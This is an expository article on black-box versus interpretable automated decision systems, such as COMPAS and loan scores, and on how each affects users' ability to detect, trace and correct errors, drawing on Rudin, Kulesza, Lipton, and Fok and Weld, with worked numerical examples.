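# Black-box and interpretable decision systems: how they affect users' ability to find and fix errors

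## Black boxes, interpretable models and the steps of correcting an error

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use automated systems to score, classify, recommend and advise. Such a system takes in information about a case, such as a loan applicant's payment history, and returns an output, such as a risk score. Some outputs are wrong. A *black box* is a system whose user sees the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can read how it computes its output; the standard example is a points score that fits on a card. Whether people catch and repair more mistakes with an interpretable model than with a black box depends on why the workings are hidden, what went wrong, who is looking, and what that person has the power to change.

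### Secrecy and complexity

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguished two things that can keep a user from understanding how a system works. A function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it proprietary. Some systems are opaque for both reasons, but each also occurs alone.

COMPAS, a score that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of reoffending, is the usual example of a system that is secret but not very complex. Its documentation describes a weighted sum. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), the company condenses 137 questionnaire answers into a few subscales, such as history of violence, multiplies each subscale and two age variables by a weight, and adds up the results. A defendant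 who knew the weights could check the sum on paper, but the documentation prints each one only as the letter *w*, so nobody outside the company can recompute a score. Outsiders also cannot verify that the description is accurate. Rudin and colleagues plotted scores against age and found that the lowest scores follow a bent line, whereas the documented formula implies a straight one. This suggests that the real formula differs from the documented one, but they could only conjecture this because only the company has the real formula.

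A neural network with published weights is complex but not secret. It computes its output through layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, which are set during training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) compares what outsiders can get from open-weight and closed language models. Open-weight models give them all the internal states and the probability of every possible output, while closed models give them little more than text. But access to all these numbers is not enough to understand how a network produces its output. OpenAI, which makes some of the most widely used language models, described neural networks in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

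Whether a model is too complex to understand depends on the reader and the reader's tools, and language models can now be readers too. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the 20,486 weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout. Without running the network, each translated it into an ordinary program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states the team tried. The network was an easy case because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had composed it from a plan and left all but 815 of the weights at zero. When the team gave Astra networks trained in the usual way on three games, it worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games work.

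Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage, planted a known relationship in most of them, and asked Astra to describe what each network computed. Reading the raw weights with no tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable and recovered one type of relationship in only one run of three. With a calculator it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well when the calculator returned only the network's predictions and Astra could not see the weights.

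So an investigator can get past a fair amount of complexity by running a system repeatedly on chosen inputs. These networks are tiny compared with a commercial language model, and the result may not carry over. Still, it suggests that secrecy is a harder barrier than complexity in one respect. Rudin points out that outsiders may be unable even to query a proprietary model, and if the owner refuses them access, they can't use this method, whatever tools they have.

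A disclosed algorithm can still be too complex to understand, and European law now recognises this. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which of his personal data the firm used and how. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the contested material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

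### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes two common ways to show people how a model works. Designers can build a simple model from the start, or keep a complex one and add an explanation.

Rudin describes a simple model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and it predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida, where, by Rudin's account, they were as accurate as COMPAS. She also describes a five-line points score in which, for example, two or more prior arrests add a point and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. A total of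 0 corresponds to a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 1 to 50%.

An interpretable model need not be short. Rudin describes a lending model that refuses any applicant who meets at least one of many separate conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". The full list might have hundreds of conditions, but a refused applicant needs to see only the one that applied to her. The people who maintain the model still have to deal with the full list.

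A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One common kind, the *feature attribution*, scores how much each feature, or piece of input information, influenced one output. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan request, for which an attribution might show how much the applicant's job, salary and age each mattered.

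An explanation of a black-box model may not match what the model computed. Suppose a model predicts arrest from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions with a rule about race, and anyone who took that rule as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race. In this example from Rudin, the explanation lacks *soundness*, the degree to which its claims about the system are true. An explanation can also lack *completeness*, the degree to which it covers everything the system uses. Rudin shows heat maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier, and the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the evidence was in the image but not how the classifier used it. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable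 models, a position that has drawn serious objections.

For some tasks, no interpretable model is as capable as a black box. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes small language models whose builders forced most of the weights to zero so that people could trace the remaining connections. The models became less capable as they became easier to interpret, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. An interpretable model also may not help the people who use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability by what users can do, not by what appeals to the modeller's intuition.

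### Where errors come from

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts errors by where the defect enters: the training data, the model, or the input at the time of use. The last group includes both garbled inputs and sound inputs that the model was never built to handle. These need different remedies, so it is better to count them separately, making four causes in all.

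The first is a wrong input, which can make the score wrong even when the formula is excellent. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin calculates that if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. (With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%.)

An error can also start earlier, with a defect in the training data. Liu and Yang deliberately created such a defect in one of their simulated datasets by leaving many deaths among women farmers over 65 unrecorded, as might happen when families take dying patients home. The network trained on these records underestimated the risk for every patient in that group. Another such defect is a *spurious signal*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. If every bird in a set of training photographs appears against blue sky, a model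 may learn to recognise sky instead of birds.

Defects can also be in the model itself, regardless of the data. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a coding bug that resets some of a network's weights. In a points score, the equivalent is a badly chosen weight.

Finally, a case may be unlike those the model was built for. Rudin warns that a medical model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new x-ray equipment. Such errors can occur even when the data are entered correctly and the model is the one its builders intended.

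### The steps of a correction, and who can take them

To correct an error, someone has to notice that an output is wrong, find the cause, change something, and check that the change worked. Seeing how a system works might help with some of these steps but not others, so "explanations help users correct errors" is four separate claims, and an experiment may test only one of them.

Knowing how a system works may matter least for noticing an error, which mainly requires an independent idea of the right answer. One would expect it to matter most for locating the cause. Making a change takes authority or access as well as understanding. Checking the correction is easy to forget, but it is needed because the correction may fail to take effect, or may fix one case and spoil others.

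The steps a person can take to correct an error depend on their role. The person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant or a defendant, often knows the facts of her own case better than anyone. She can contest the decision, but she sees only one of the model's outputs and cannot alter the model. The person the system advises, such as a judge, doctor or loan officer, sees many outputs, can overrule any of them, and may know things that are not in the database. He usually cannot alter the model either.

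The person who builds or personalises a system can correct it. Teso and colleagues contrast users who only observe explanations with users who have control, and their main example of control is EluciDebug, a research prototype that sorts email. It shows the user which words count towards which folder, and by how much. Suppose it files a colleague's message about baseball under work. The user can give *instance feedback* by supplying the right label for the whole message, or *feature feedback* by telling the system that "baseball" should count towards personal mail. A professional developer has further options, such as repairing the training data or replacing the model.

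### A loan score with one mistyped number

A hypothetical lender scores applicants by adding points. Each late payment in the past two years adds 2 points, a job held for less than a year adds 3, and each other open loan adds 1. The lender treats a total of 15 or more as high risk and refuses the loan. One applicant has made one late payment, started her job seven months ago and has two other open loans. A clerk enters 10 late payments instead of 1.

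| Item | Rule | As the clerk typed it | As it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 points each | 10, so 20 points | 1, so 2 points |
| Job held for less than a year | 3 points | yes, 3 points | yes, 3 points |
| Other open loans | 1 point each | 2, so 2 points | 2, so 2 points |
| Total | 15 or more is high risk | 25 | 7 |

Suppose the refusal letter prints the sum with its rules. The applicant sees "10 late payments" and knows it is false, so she notices the error and its cause at the same time. She can also work out that the right total is 7, well under the limit, so the mistake is worth pursuing. The change is up to the lender, but she knows which bank statement to send. When a new letter arrives, she can check that it shows 1 late payment and 7 points.

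Now suppose the letter contains only the words "high risk". She may feel this is unfair, but many people with new jobs and two loans might feel the same and be wrong. She cannot tell whether the rating results from a typing error or a strict policy. All she can do is ask for a review and hope that whoever opens the file notices the 10.

Some cases fall in between and complicate the comparison. In the European Union she has a right to a free copy of the data the lender stores about her, as the German consumer federation vzbv explains in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). That copy would show the 10 even if the formula stayed secret. She could then have the entry corrected, though she would not know beforehand whether it had affected the decision. If the lender still rated her "high risk", she could not tell whether it had ignored the correction or had some other reason. Alternatively, the lender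 might tell her that she would have passed with four late payments or fewer, the kind of statement the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested. Since she has had only one, this would also expose the error. Part of the benefit of a printed sum therefore comes from showing the inputs, and a fair test of interpretable models has to separate this from the benefit of showing the formula.

The German credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. It uses 12 criteria instead of about 100, according to the regional paper Hallo Wochenende, and consumers can calculate it themselves, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026). Consumer advice centres still received complaints. One man wanted the recorded age of his home address corrected, and he said SCHUFA offered to do it only if he provided a registration certificate, which he would have to pay for. Others could not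 find out which factors had lowered their score. The consumer federation vzbv selected striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are, but they do show that correcting an error still depends on the bureau's procedures even when the formula is published.

Some errors don't show up in the printed sum. Suppose a second applicant has five late payments, a new job and two other loans. His total is 10 + 3 + 2 = 15, and the lender refuses him. The inputs and the addition are correct. But if the lender's records show that borrowers in new jobs have repaid just as reliably as similar borrowers in old ones, the 3 points for his new job have no basis. Without them, he would have scored 12 and received the loan. He can't discover this from the letter, because the evidence is in the outcomes of many past loans, which only the lender has.

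The printed sum does let him ask why a new job lowers his score by 3 points. vzbv collected a similar complaint from a consumer who wanted to know what his flat had to do with his finances. The question is reasonable, but he could not answer it by reading the score, because how relevant a criterion looks may not match how well it predicts default. Correcting a weight also takes more work than correcting an entry. Correcting the clerk's 10 affects one applicant, who can check the result herself. Removing the 3-point deduction changes the score of everyone in a new job, and the lender would have to rerun the score on past loans to learn whether it now separates good borrowers from bad ones better.

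## Arguments that hidden reasoning prevents correction, and the objections

The case against black boxes starts with the user's *mental model*, the internal picture of a system that she uses to predict what it will do and decide how to act. If she cannot see the system's reasons, this picture is often wrong, which leads her to make the wrong correction. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* and cite earlier experiments in support. In one, the users who understood a learning system best were also best at making it behave as they wanted. This is only a correlation, and quick learners may simply do well at both.

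Professionals make such mistakes too. According to Rudin and colleagues, journalists at ProPublica guessed wrongly how COMPAS scores depend on age, and so concluded that race itself raised the scores.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on how people form their picture of a system. Participants learned to predict an AI system's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, then described the system's rule in their own words. With the two more accurate sets of explanations, 14 and 17 people got the rule right, compared with only 4 and 2 for the other two sets. So bad information about a system's reasons does spoil people's picture of it, though a few errors seem to do little harm. The participants did not go on to correct the system.

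The argument has some gaps. A user can learn a good deal about a black box by trying inputs, as GPT-6 Astra did with the simulated patient networks. She can also repair a system she doesn't understand by relabelling its mistakes until they stop. Even if hidden reasons usually leave users with a wrong idea of how the system works, showing the reasons may not give them an accurate one, because people may skip or misread them.

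### What a label leaves open

Kulesza and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants her email program to sort messages from her colleague Bob. Messages about hockey should go to "sports", messages about their joint work to "project", and everything else to "Bob". If the program misfiles a hockey message from Bob and Alice moves it to "sports", she gives the program the right label but not her reason for it. The program could then treat all of Bob's messages as sports, or all hockey messages, or only hockey messages from Bob.

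The type of classifier in their prototype, EluciDebug, shows how this happens. It estimates how typical a word is of a folder by adding 1 to the number of times the word appears there, then dividing by the number of words in the folder plus the number of different words in all the folders. Suppose "sports" contains 100 words, there are 100 different words overall, and neither "Bob" nor "hockey" has appeared in "sports". Both words have an estimate of 1/200. If Alice moves in a message containing only those two words, both estimates rise to 2/202. The estimate for "hockey" almost doubles, as she intended, but so does the estimate for "Bob", which makes Bob's next message about the project more likely to be put in "sports" by mistake.

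If Alice later files a project message from Bob under "project", that is evidence that the sender wasn't the reason. But she has to wait for such messages, and the hockey season may be over before she has enough of them. Longer messages make the problem worse. If a message has 10 different words, any combination of them could make it a sports message, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible rules. Each further yes-or-no label can at best halve that number, so she would need at least 10 more labels to identify one rule. With feature feedback, she could tell the program that "hockey" was the reason.

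This argument supports letting users state their reasons, which is different from letting them see the system's. An ordinary email filter accepts a rule such as "hockey goes to sports" without revealing how the program sorts everything else. Seeing the program's reasons lets Alice tell whether it already relies on "hockey" and whether her rule took effect. An experiment that gives one group both explanations and feature feedback, and the other group neither, cannot separate the benefit of seeing the system's reasons from the benefit of stating one's own.

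### The case against explained black boxes

Rudin's first argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions is that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, she says, it would itself be a readable version of the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

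Errors are harder to trace when the explanation can also be wrong. A user who sees a strange explanation has to work out whether the fault is in the model or in the explanation. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the model is at fault in 50 and the explanation method in 100, independently of each other, and that every fault makes the explanation look odd. The user will see about 145 odd explanations, and in about 95 of them the model is not at fault.

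Rudin also argues that complicated models make input errors more likely and harder to notice. At the 1% rate of typing errors she assumes for COMPAS, the full questionnaire would have a 73% chance of containing an error, compared with about 3% for a form with three entries. But *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) acknowledges that the COMPAS score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the questionnaire's items, which would lower the chance to about 23%. A shorter form would reduce typing errors even if the formula stayed secret, so part of this argument is about the length of the form, not hidden reasoning.

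The same paper argues that when a score's reasoning is hidden, it is hard to adjust the score for facts it leaves out. Suppose a judge knows that a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme, which is not in the database. If she can't see how many points the score adds for age or past crimes, she has no scale for deciding how many to take off for the programme.

Rudin's best practical example comes from New York, where she helped predict electrical failures, including manhole fires, from messy records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Because power engineers could read the simple models, they could comment on them, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data. Fixing these problems improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm had. However, no second team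 worked with an explained black box for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement depended on using a simple model.

Defenders of explanations reply that an approximation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can help doctors understand what a system does and can make doctor and system more accurate together. Rudin herself grants something similar about a neural network for reading x-rays, which had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word indicated the type of equipment rather than disease, and she writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

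Her logical argument also applies mainly to explanations of a whole model. An explanation of one output can be exact without reproducing the rest of the model, just as a refused applicant needs to see only one condition from a long list. Whether existing methods explain black boxes exactly is an empirical question. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) test this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations alone. They compared four common methods, and the one that came closest depended on how strongly the features were related to one another.

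### Whether a simple model can be as accurate

The case for interpretable models would be much weaker if they made more mistakes. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data that come in tables with meaningful columns. She argues that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error rate exceeds that of the best available model by no more than a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

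*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large set of models with close to the best accuracy is likely to include a simpler model. Intuitively, a large set contains groups of similar models, and near a complicated curve there is usually a smoother one that predicts almost the same thing. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) suggests why the set is often large. When outcomes depend partly on chance, complicated models tend to fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of these have close to the best accuracy.

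The argument therefore depends on the problem being noisy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, contrasts noisy problems with image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. She was more hopeful about vision in her earlier paper, which described networks that identify a bird by comparing its parts with typical examples, about as accurately as the black boxes they came from.

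*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model designed to be interpretable, which has to pass its output through a fixed set of concepts. The paper also argues against post-hoc explanations by citing the Rashomon effect, where many different models are equally good, so that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes an arbitrary choice among them. This should not matter to someone repairing a system, because the chosen model is the one that made the mistake, but it could matter to a refused borrower. If the lender tells her what to change and then retrains its model, the new one may be just as accurate and still refuse her after she makes the change.

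The measured accuracy gap between black-box and interpretable models varies, largely because of differences in what counts as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On all seven, the best black box scored between 0.015 and 0.190 higher than the better of two traditional interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree. XNNTab is a neural network designed to be interpretable. When it is included, the black boxes lead by at most 0.02 on five datasets and by 0.064 on another, while XNNTab scores highest on the seventh. Rudin would also include other interpretable models, such as additive models, which draw a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. In an earlier comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, reviewed in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine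 Learning* (2025), black boxes were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited.

A good simple model may also be hard to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In classification tasks, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which would perform best. Methods designed to keep models small also took much longer to train. Rudin acknowledges this difficulty but thinks the extra effort is justified when the stakes are high.

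Simple models compete best on noisy problems, where it is often impossible to tell whether a single prediction was wrong. If a defendant with a predicted risk of 27% is later arrested, the score may still have been right. The errors people can correct in such a system are usually in the input data or the rules.

### The vagueness of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. They might mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs by hand, even if each weight makes sense. A deep decision tree can also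 be less transparent than a compact neural network.

One of his examples suggests that being able to read a model's weights can lead a user to make the model worse. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Suppose a user sees a positive weight and makes it negative because she knows that vaccines don't cause flu. Her change may make the predictions worse, because the weight partly reflected risk factors that the model leaves out.

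Rudin agrees that no definition of interpretability can suit every purpose and wants one for each domain. For error correction, a practical definition is that the user can tell which input led to the output and what the output would have been with a different input. The loan applicant with the printed sum can do both. Lipton, discussing the right to contest automated decisions, similarly says that a useful explanation would make claims that could be shown to be false, and would give people a way to change the decision if they were. Under a definition like this, a model can be interpretable for one user and not for another, so researchers have to test whether it is interpretable for a given user.

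### Medicine that works without explanations

Another objection is that people routinely rely on things they can't explain, and are often right to. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. On this view, careful testing is a better guide than a good explanation when causes are only partly understood, and a hospital that gives up accuracy for an interpretable system will miss diseases it could have found. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice".

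Lipton describes a well-known pneumonia model that both sides can use as evidence. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed care, asthma patients would have received less of it, and the prediction would have stopped being true. Supporters of interpretable models say that a doctor who could see how asthma affected the prediction would have caught the problem. Opponents answer that the model correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose. They add that readable weights may encourage this mistake, because people take them for causes. Seeing the odd weight does prompt people to ask why asthma lowers the predicted risk, but answering that requires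 knowing how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma.

In response to the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a prejudice, *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to respect this preference. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

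Patients are affected by the errors that remain after doctors have had a chance to correct them. If a system errs in a share *e* of cases and doctors catch a share *c* of those errors, uncorrected errors remain in a share *e*(1 − *c*) of cases. Suppose a black box is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors catch a tenth of its errors, which leaves 4.5%. An interpretable model that is wrong in 7% of cases leaves fewer errors only if doctors catch more than about 36% of them. This comparison ignores correct outputs that doctors wrongly overrule. The objection assumes that interpretability does not raise *c* that much, and Rudin denies that interpretable models must have a higher *e*.

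### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) claims that when a person makes the final decision on an AI system's recommendation, an explanation helps her only to the extent that it lets her verify the recommendation. Suppose she wants to know whether there is a way through a maze, and the system answers yes and draws a path. She can check the answer by following the path, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If she wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit helps much less, because she would also need to see the shortest paths to the other two.

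Even a system that is usually wrong can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. In one example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with a system that is right only 10% of the time. She accepts its answer when she can verify it and otherwise solves the problem herself, so she is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

Most explanations of predictions can't be used this way. If a system highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, the reader learns how it reached its answer but still has to read the review to find out whether the answer is right. The system may have a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and a user who spots a bad reason may reject a correct one. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. For that purpose, an explanation that misdescribes the system but lets the user check the answer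 is better than a faithful one that doesn't.

Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 tasks from published studies, which records whether people and AI together did better than either alone. They did better together in all five tasks where the explanations let people verify the system's recommendation, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did as well when they saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves, when the results were already known. The five successful tasks were also mazes and question answering, which differ in many ways from predicting crime or income.

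A later fact-checking experiment also supports giving people material they can check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants judged eight claims with the help of AI verdicts, some of which were wrong. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and some saw neither, but all could open the source documents. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly rated the documents the most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. They also found the explanations helpful, and those who reported relying more on the AI tended to use the explanations more. These are ratings of usefulness, and people can be wrong about what helps them.

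The claim about verification is compatible with the argument from mental models, because Fok and Weld limit the claim to decisions about single cases and say that faithful explanations may well help with debugging. Alice can see that a message is in the wrong folder without an explanation, but she needs one to find out why. The refused loan applicant is in between, because she can verify the entries and the addition on her printed sum but not whether a new job deserves 3 points.

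*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an ideal reasoner who already has the features of a case, *x*, and the system's prediction, *ŷ*, gains nothing from an explanation, *z*. If *R* is the best average result she could achieve with the information she has, then *R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *ŷ*). A computer produces *z* from *x* and *ŷ*, so *z* can't contain any information about the case that they lack. The proof doesn't apply to a loan applicant who has never seen the data the lender used, and it concerns decisions about cases, not repairs to the system.

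Real people, unlike ideal reasoners, may fail to extract all the information in the features, so an explanation can help them even when it does not directly indicate the right answer. Verification may therefore not be the only way explanations help. But Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

### Predictions that experiments can test

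If an explanation helps only by making up for what people overlook or misread, then whether it helps depends on how people behave, and argument alone cannot settle that. The two sides make different predictions about this behavior, which experiments can test.

If researchers plant errors in a model's outputs, Rudin's argument suggests that people who can read the model will notice more of them than people who can't. Fok and Weld would expect no improvement unless the display contains something people can check for themselves.

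The argument from mental models predicts most clearly that, once users know an output is wrong, those who see the system's reasons should find the cause sooner and need fewer corrections. Those with the most accurate picture of the system should do best. If people who only supply labels repair the system just as quickly, the argument fails. A good test would compare four groups, covering every combination of with or without explanations and with or without feature feedback. Otherwise, the benefit of seeing reasons couldn't be separated from the benefit of stating them.

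Researchers can test whether faithfulness matters by building a known defect into a model, then giving some people a true account of it and others a misleading one. Rudin would expect the second group to repair the wrong thing. Fok and Weld could accept that result but would expect little difference between the groups if people only had to accept or reject single answers they could check.

The dispute about medicine is the hardest to test. Researchers would need to find a task on which the black box is more accurate, then count the errors that remain after people intervene, including any they introduce by changing correct outputs. Comparing two systems of equal accuracy is easier, but the objection from medicine is about cases where accuracy differs.

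## Design principles for systems that users can inspect and correct

In Explanatory Debugging, the system explains each prediction, and the user corrects the system by editing the explanation. Teso and colleagues call this approach the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning, where users help to train a model.

Kulesza and colleagues set out seven principles for systems that users can inspect and correct. Explanations should be sound, complete and not overwhelming. Users should be able to act on an explanation and reverse what they did, and the system should always use their feedback and show the small changes that result. Experiments support some of these principles, but others rest mostly on the designers' judgement.

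The approach grew out of a small paper-based study. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) asked nine students to correct a simulated program that labelled passages of a transcript, for example as someone seeking information. A researcher had labelled the passages by hand, and the team had then changed 30% of the labels at random. At first almost all the students thought the program looked for single keywords. After they had worked with printed explanations, seven thought it used relationships between passages and five thought it used combinations of words. Explanations can therefore change people's mental models, which the approach requires. However, students who realised that the program used probabilities still expected it to follow fixed rules.

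### Questions an explanation can answer

An explanation can answer any of several types of question about a system, which Lim and Dey call intelligibility types. Kulesza and colleagues used Lim and Dey's list. The table applies six of the types to Alice, the engineer whose email program put a message from Bob in the wrong folder. Lim and Dey were interested in understanding in general, so the types only roughly match the steps of correction.

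| Type | What Alice might learn | Step it helps with most |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The program is only 55% sure that the message belongs in "sports" | Noticing the error |
| Why | "Bob" and "hockey" both counted towards "sports" | Finding the cause |
| Why not | "Deadline" counted towards "project", but not by enough | Finding the cause |
| Inputs | The program uses the sender, subject line and text, but not attachments | Ruling out causes |
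| Model | The program combines the evidence from words with the size of each folder | Choosing a change |
| What if | Giving "Bob" less weight would move 12 messages | Choosing a change and checking it |

Alice can use the program's certainty to decide which messages to check first, but it won't help her find mistakes the program made with high certainty. Only the "what if" type lets her see, before she makes a correction, that it will cause errors in other cases.

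### Sound, complete and not overwhelming

In EluciDebug, the email prototype, the "why" explanation is a cloud of words from the message. The size of each word depends on how much more likely it is in one folder than in the other. If "stanley" is three times as likely in messages about hockey as in messages about baseball, and appears twice in a message, it multiplies the odds that the message is about hockey by 3² = 9. The explanation is sound because the program uses these same ratios to make its predictions.

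For completeness, the display includes a bar chart of folder sizes, because the program is more likely to choose the larger folder when a message's words are inconclusive. A separate panel lists every word the program can use, including words that aren't in the current message. To avoid overwhelming people, the program starts with only 10 words, and the "why" explanation covers the message on the screen rather than the program in general.

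An explanation of a large model is hard to make both complete and easy to read. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a model with 10,000 features that shows the user only the 10 most important for each prediction. The cause of an error may be among the missing features. Suppose a message contains 10 words that each add half a point for "sports" and 600 that each add a hundredth of a point for "project". "Project" wins by 6 points to 5, yet all 10 words in the explanation favour "sports". The user can't tell from them why the message went to "project", or which other words' weights to change.

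Designers can also explain a neural network as if it were a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. The tree may be easy to follow, but it is a different model, so the explanation is less sound. This is a bigger problem for users who want to correct the system than for those who only want a rough idea of it. A question that a user changes in the tree may not correspond to anything in the network.

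Kulesza and colleagues suggest that designers either choose a model that needs little simplification to explain or reduce the number of features. Their prototype, EluciDebug, does both. Its classifier multiplies word probabilities, which is easy to show users, and it can incorporate a correction immediately. The team had planned to allow up to 50 words as features, but in tests the classifier did no better with 50 than with 10.

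A simpler model may be less accurate, and a short list of features may leave out one that a user needs. EluciDebug reduces the second problem by letting users add words. But when its developers later reanalysed the prototype's trial, classifiers that used all the words in the labelled messages did better than those limited to a short list. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether other kinds of model could meet their principles, and by 2022 Teso and colleagues still knew of no general method that satisfied all of them.

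### How much soundness and completeness matter

Much of the evidence for these principles comes from *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of music recommendations. The researchers built a recommender that chose artists by finding the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose tastes were most like the user's. It then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science were given printed explanations and listened to up to eight recommended songs each. After each song, they said why they thought the system had picked it.

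The explanations came in four versions. The first was as sound and complete as the team could make it. The second described the 100 trees accurately but showed only 5 of the 15 similar listeners and left out the system's certainty and the overview of how it worked. The third included everything the second left out but replaced the trees with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The fourth was in between in both soundness and completeness.

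People who saw the sound and complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding. The team had expected this version to overload people and the middle version to work best, but most people who saw the middle version scored near the bottom. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. Participants in the two groups with the most complete explanations mentioned features the system used 5.5 times on average and features it didn't use 4.6 times, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 times in the other groups. Those who saw sound but incomplete explanations were among those who understood the system least.

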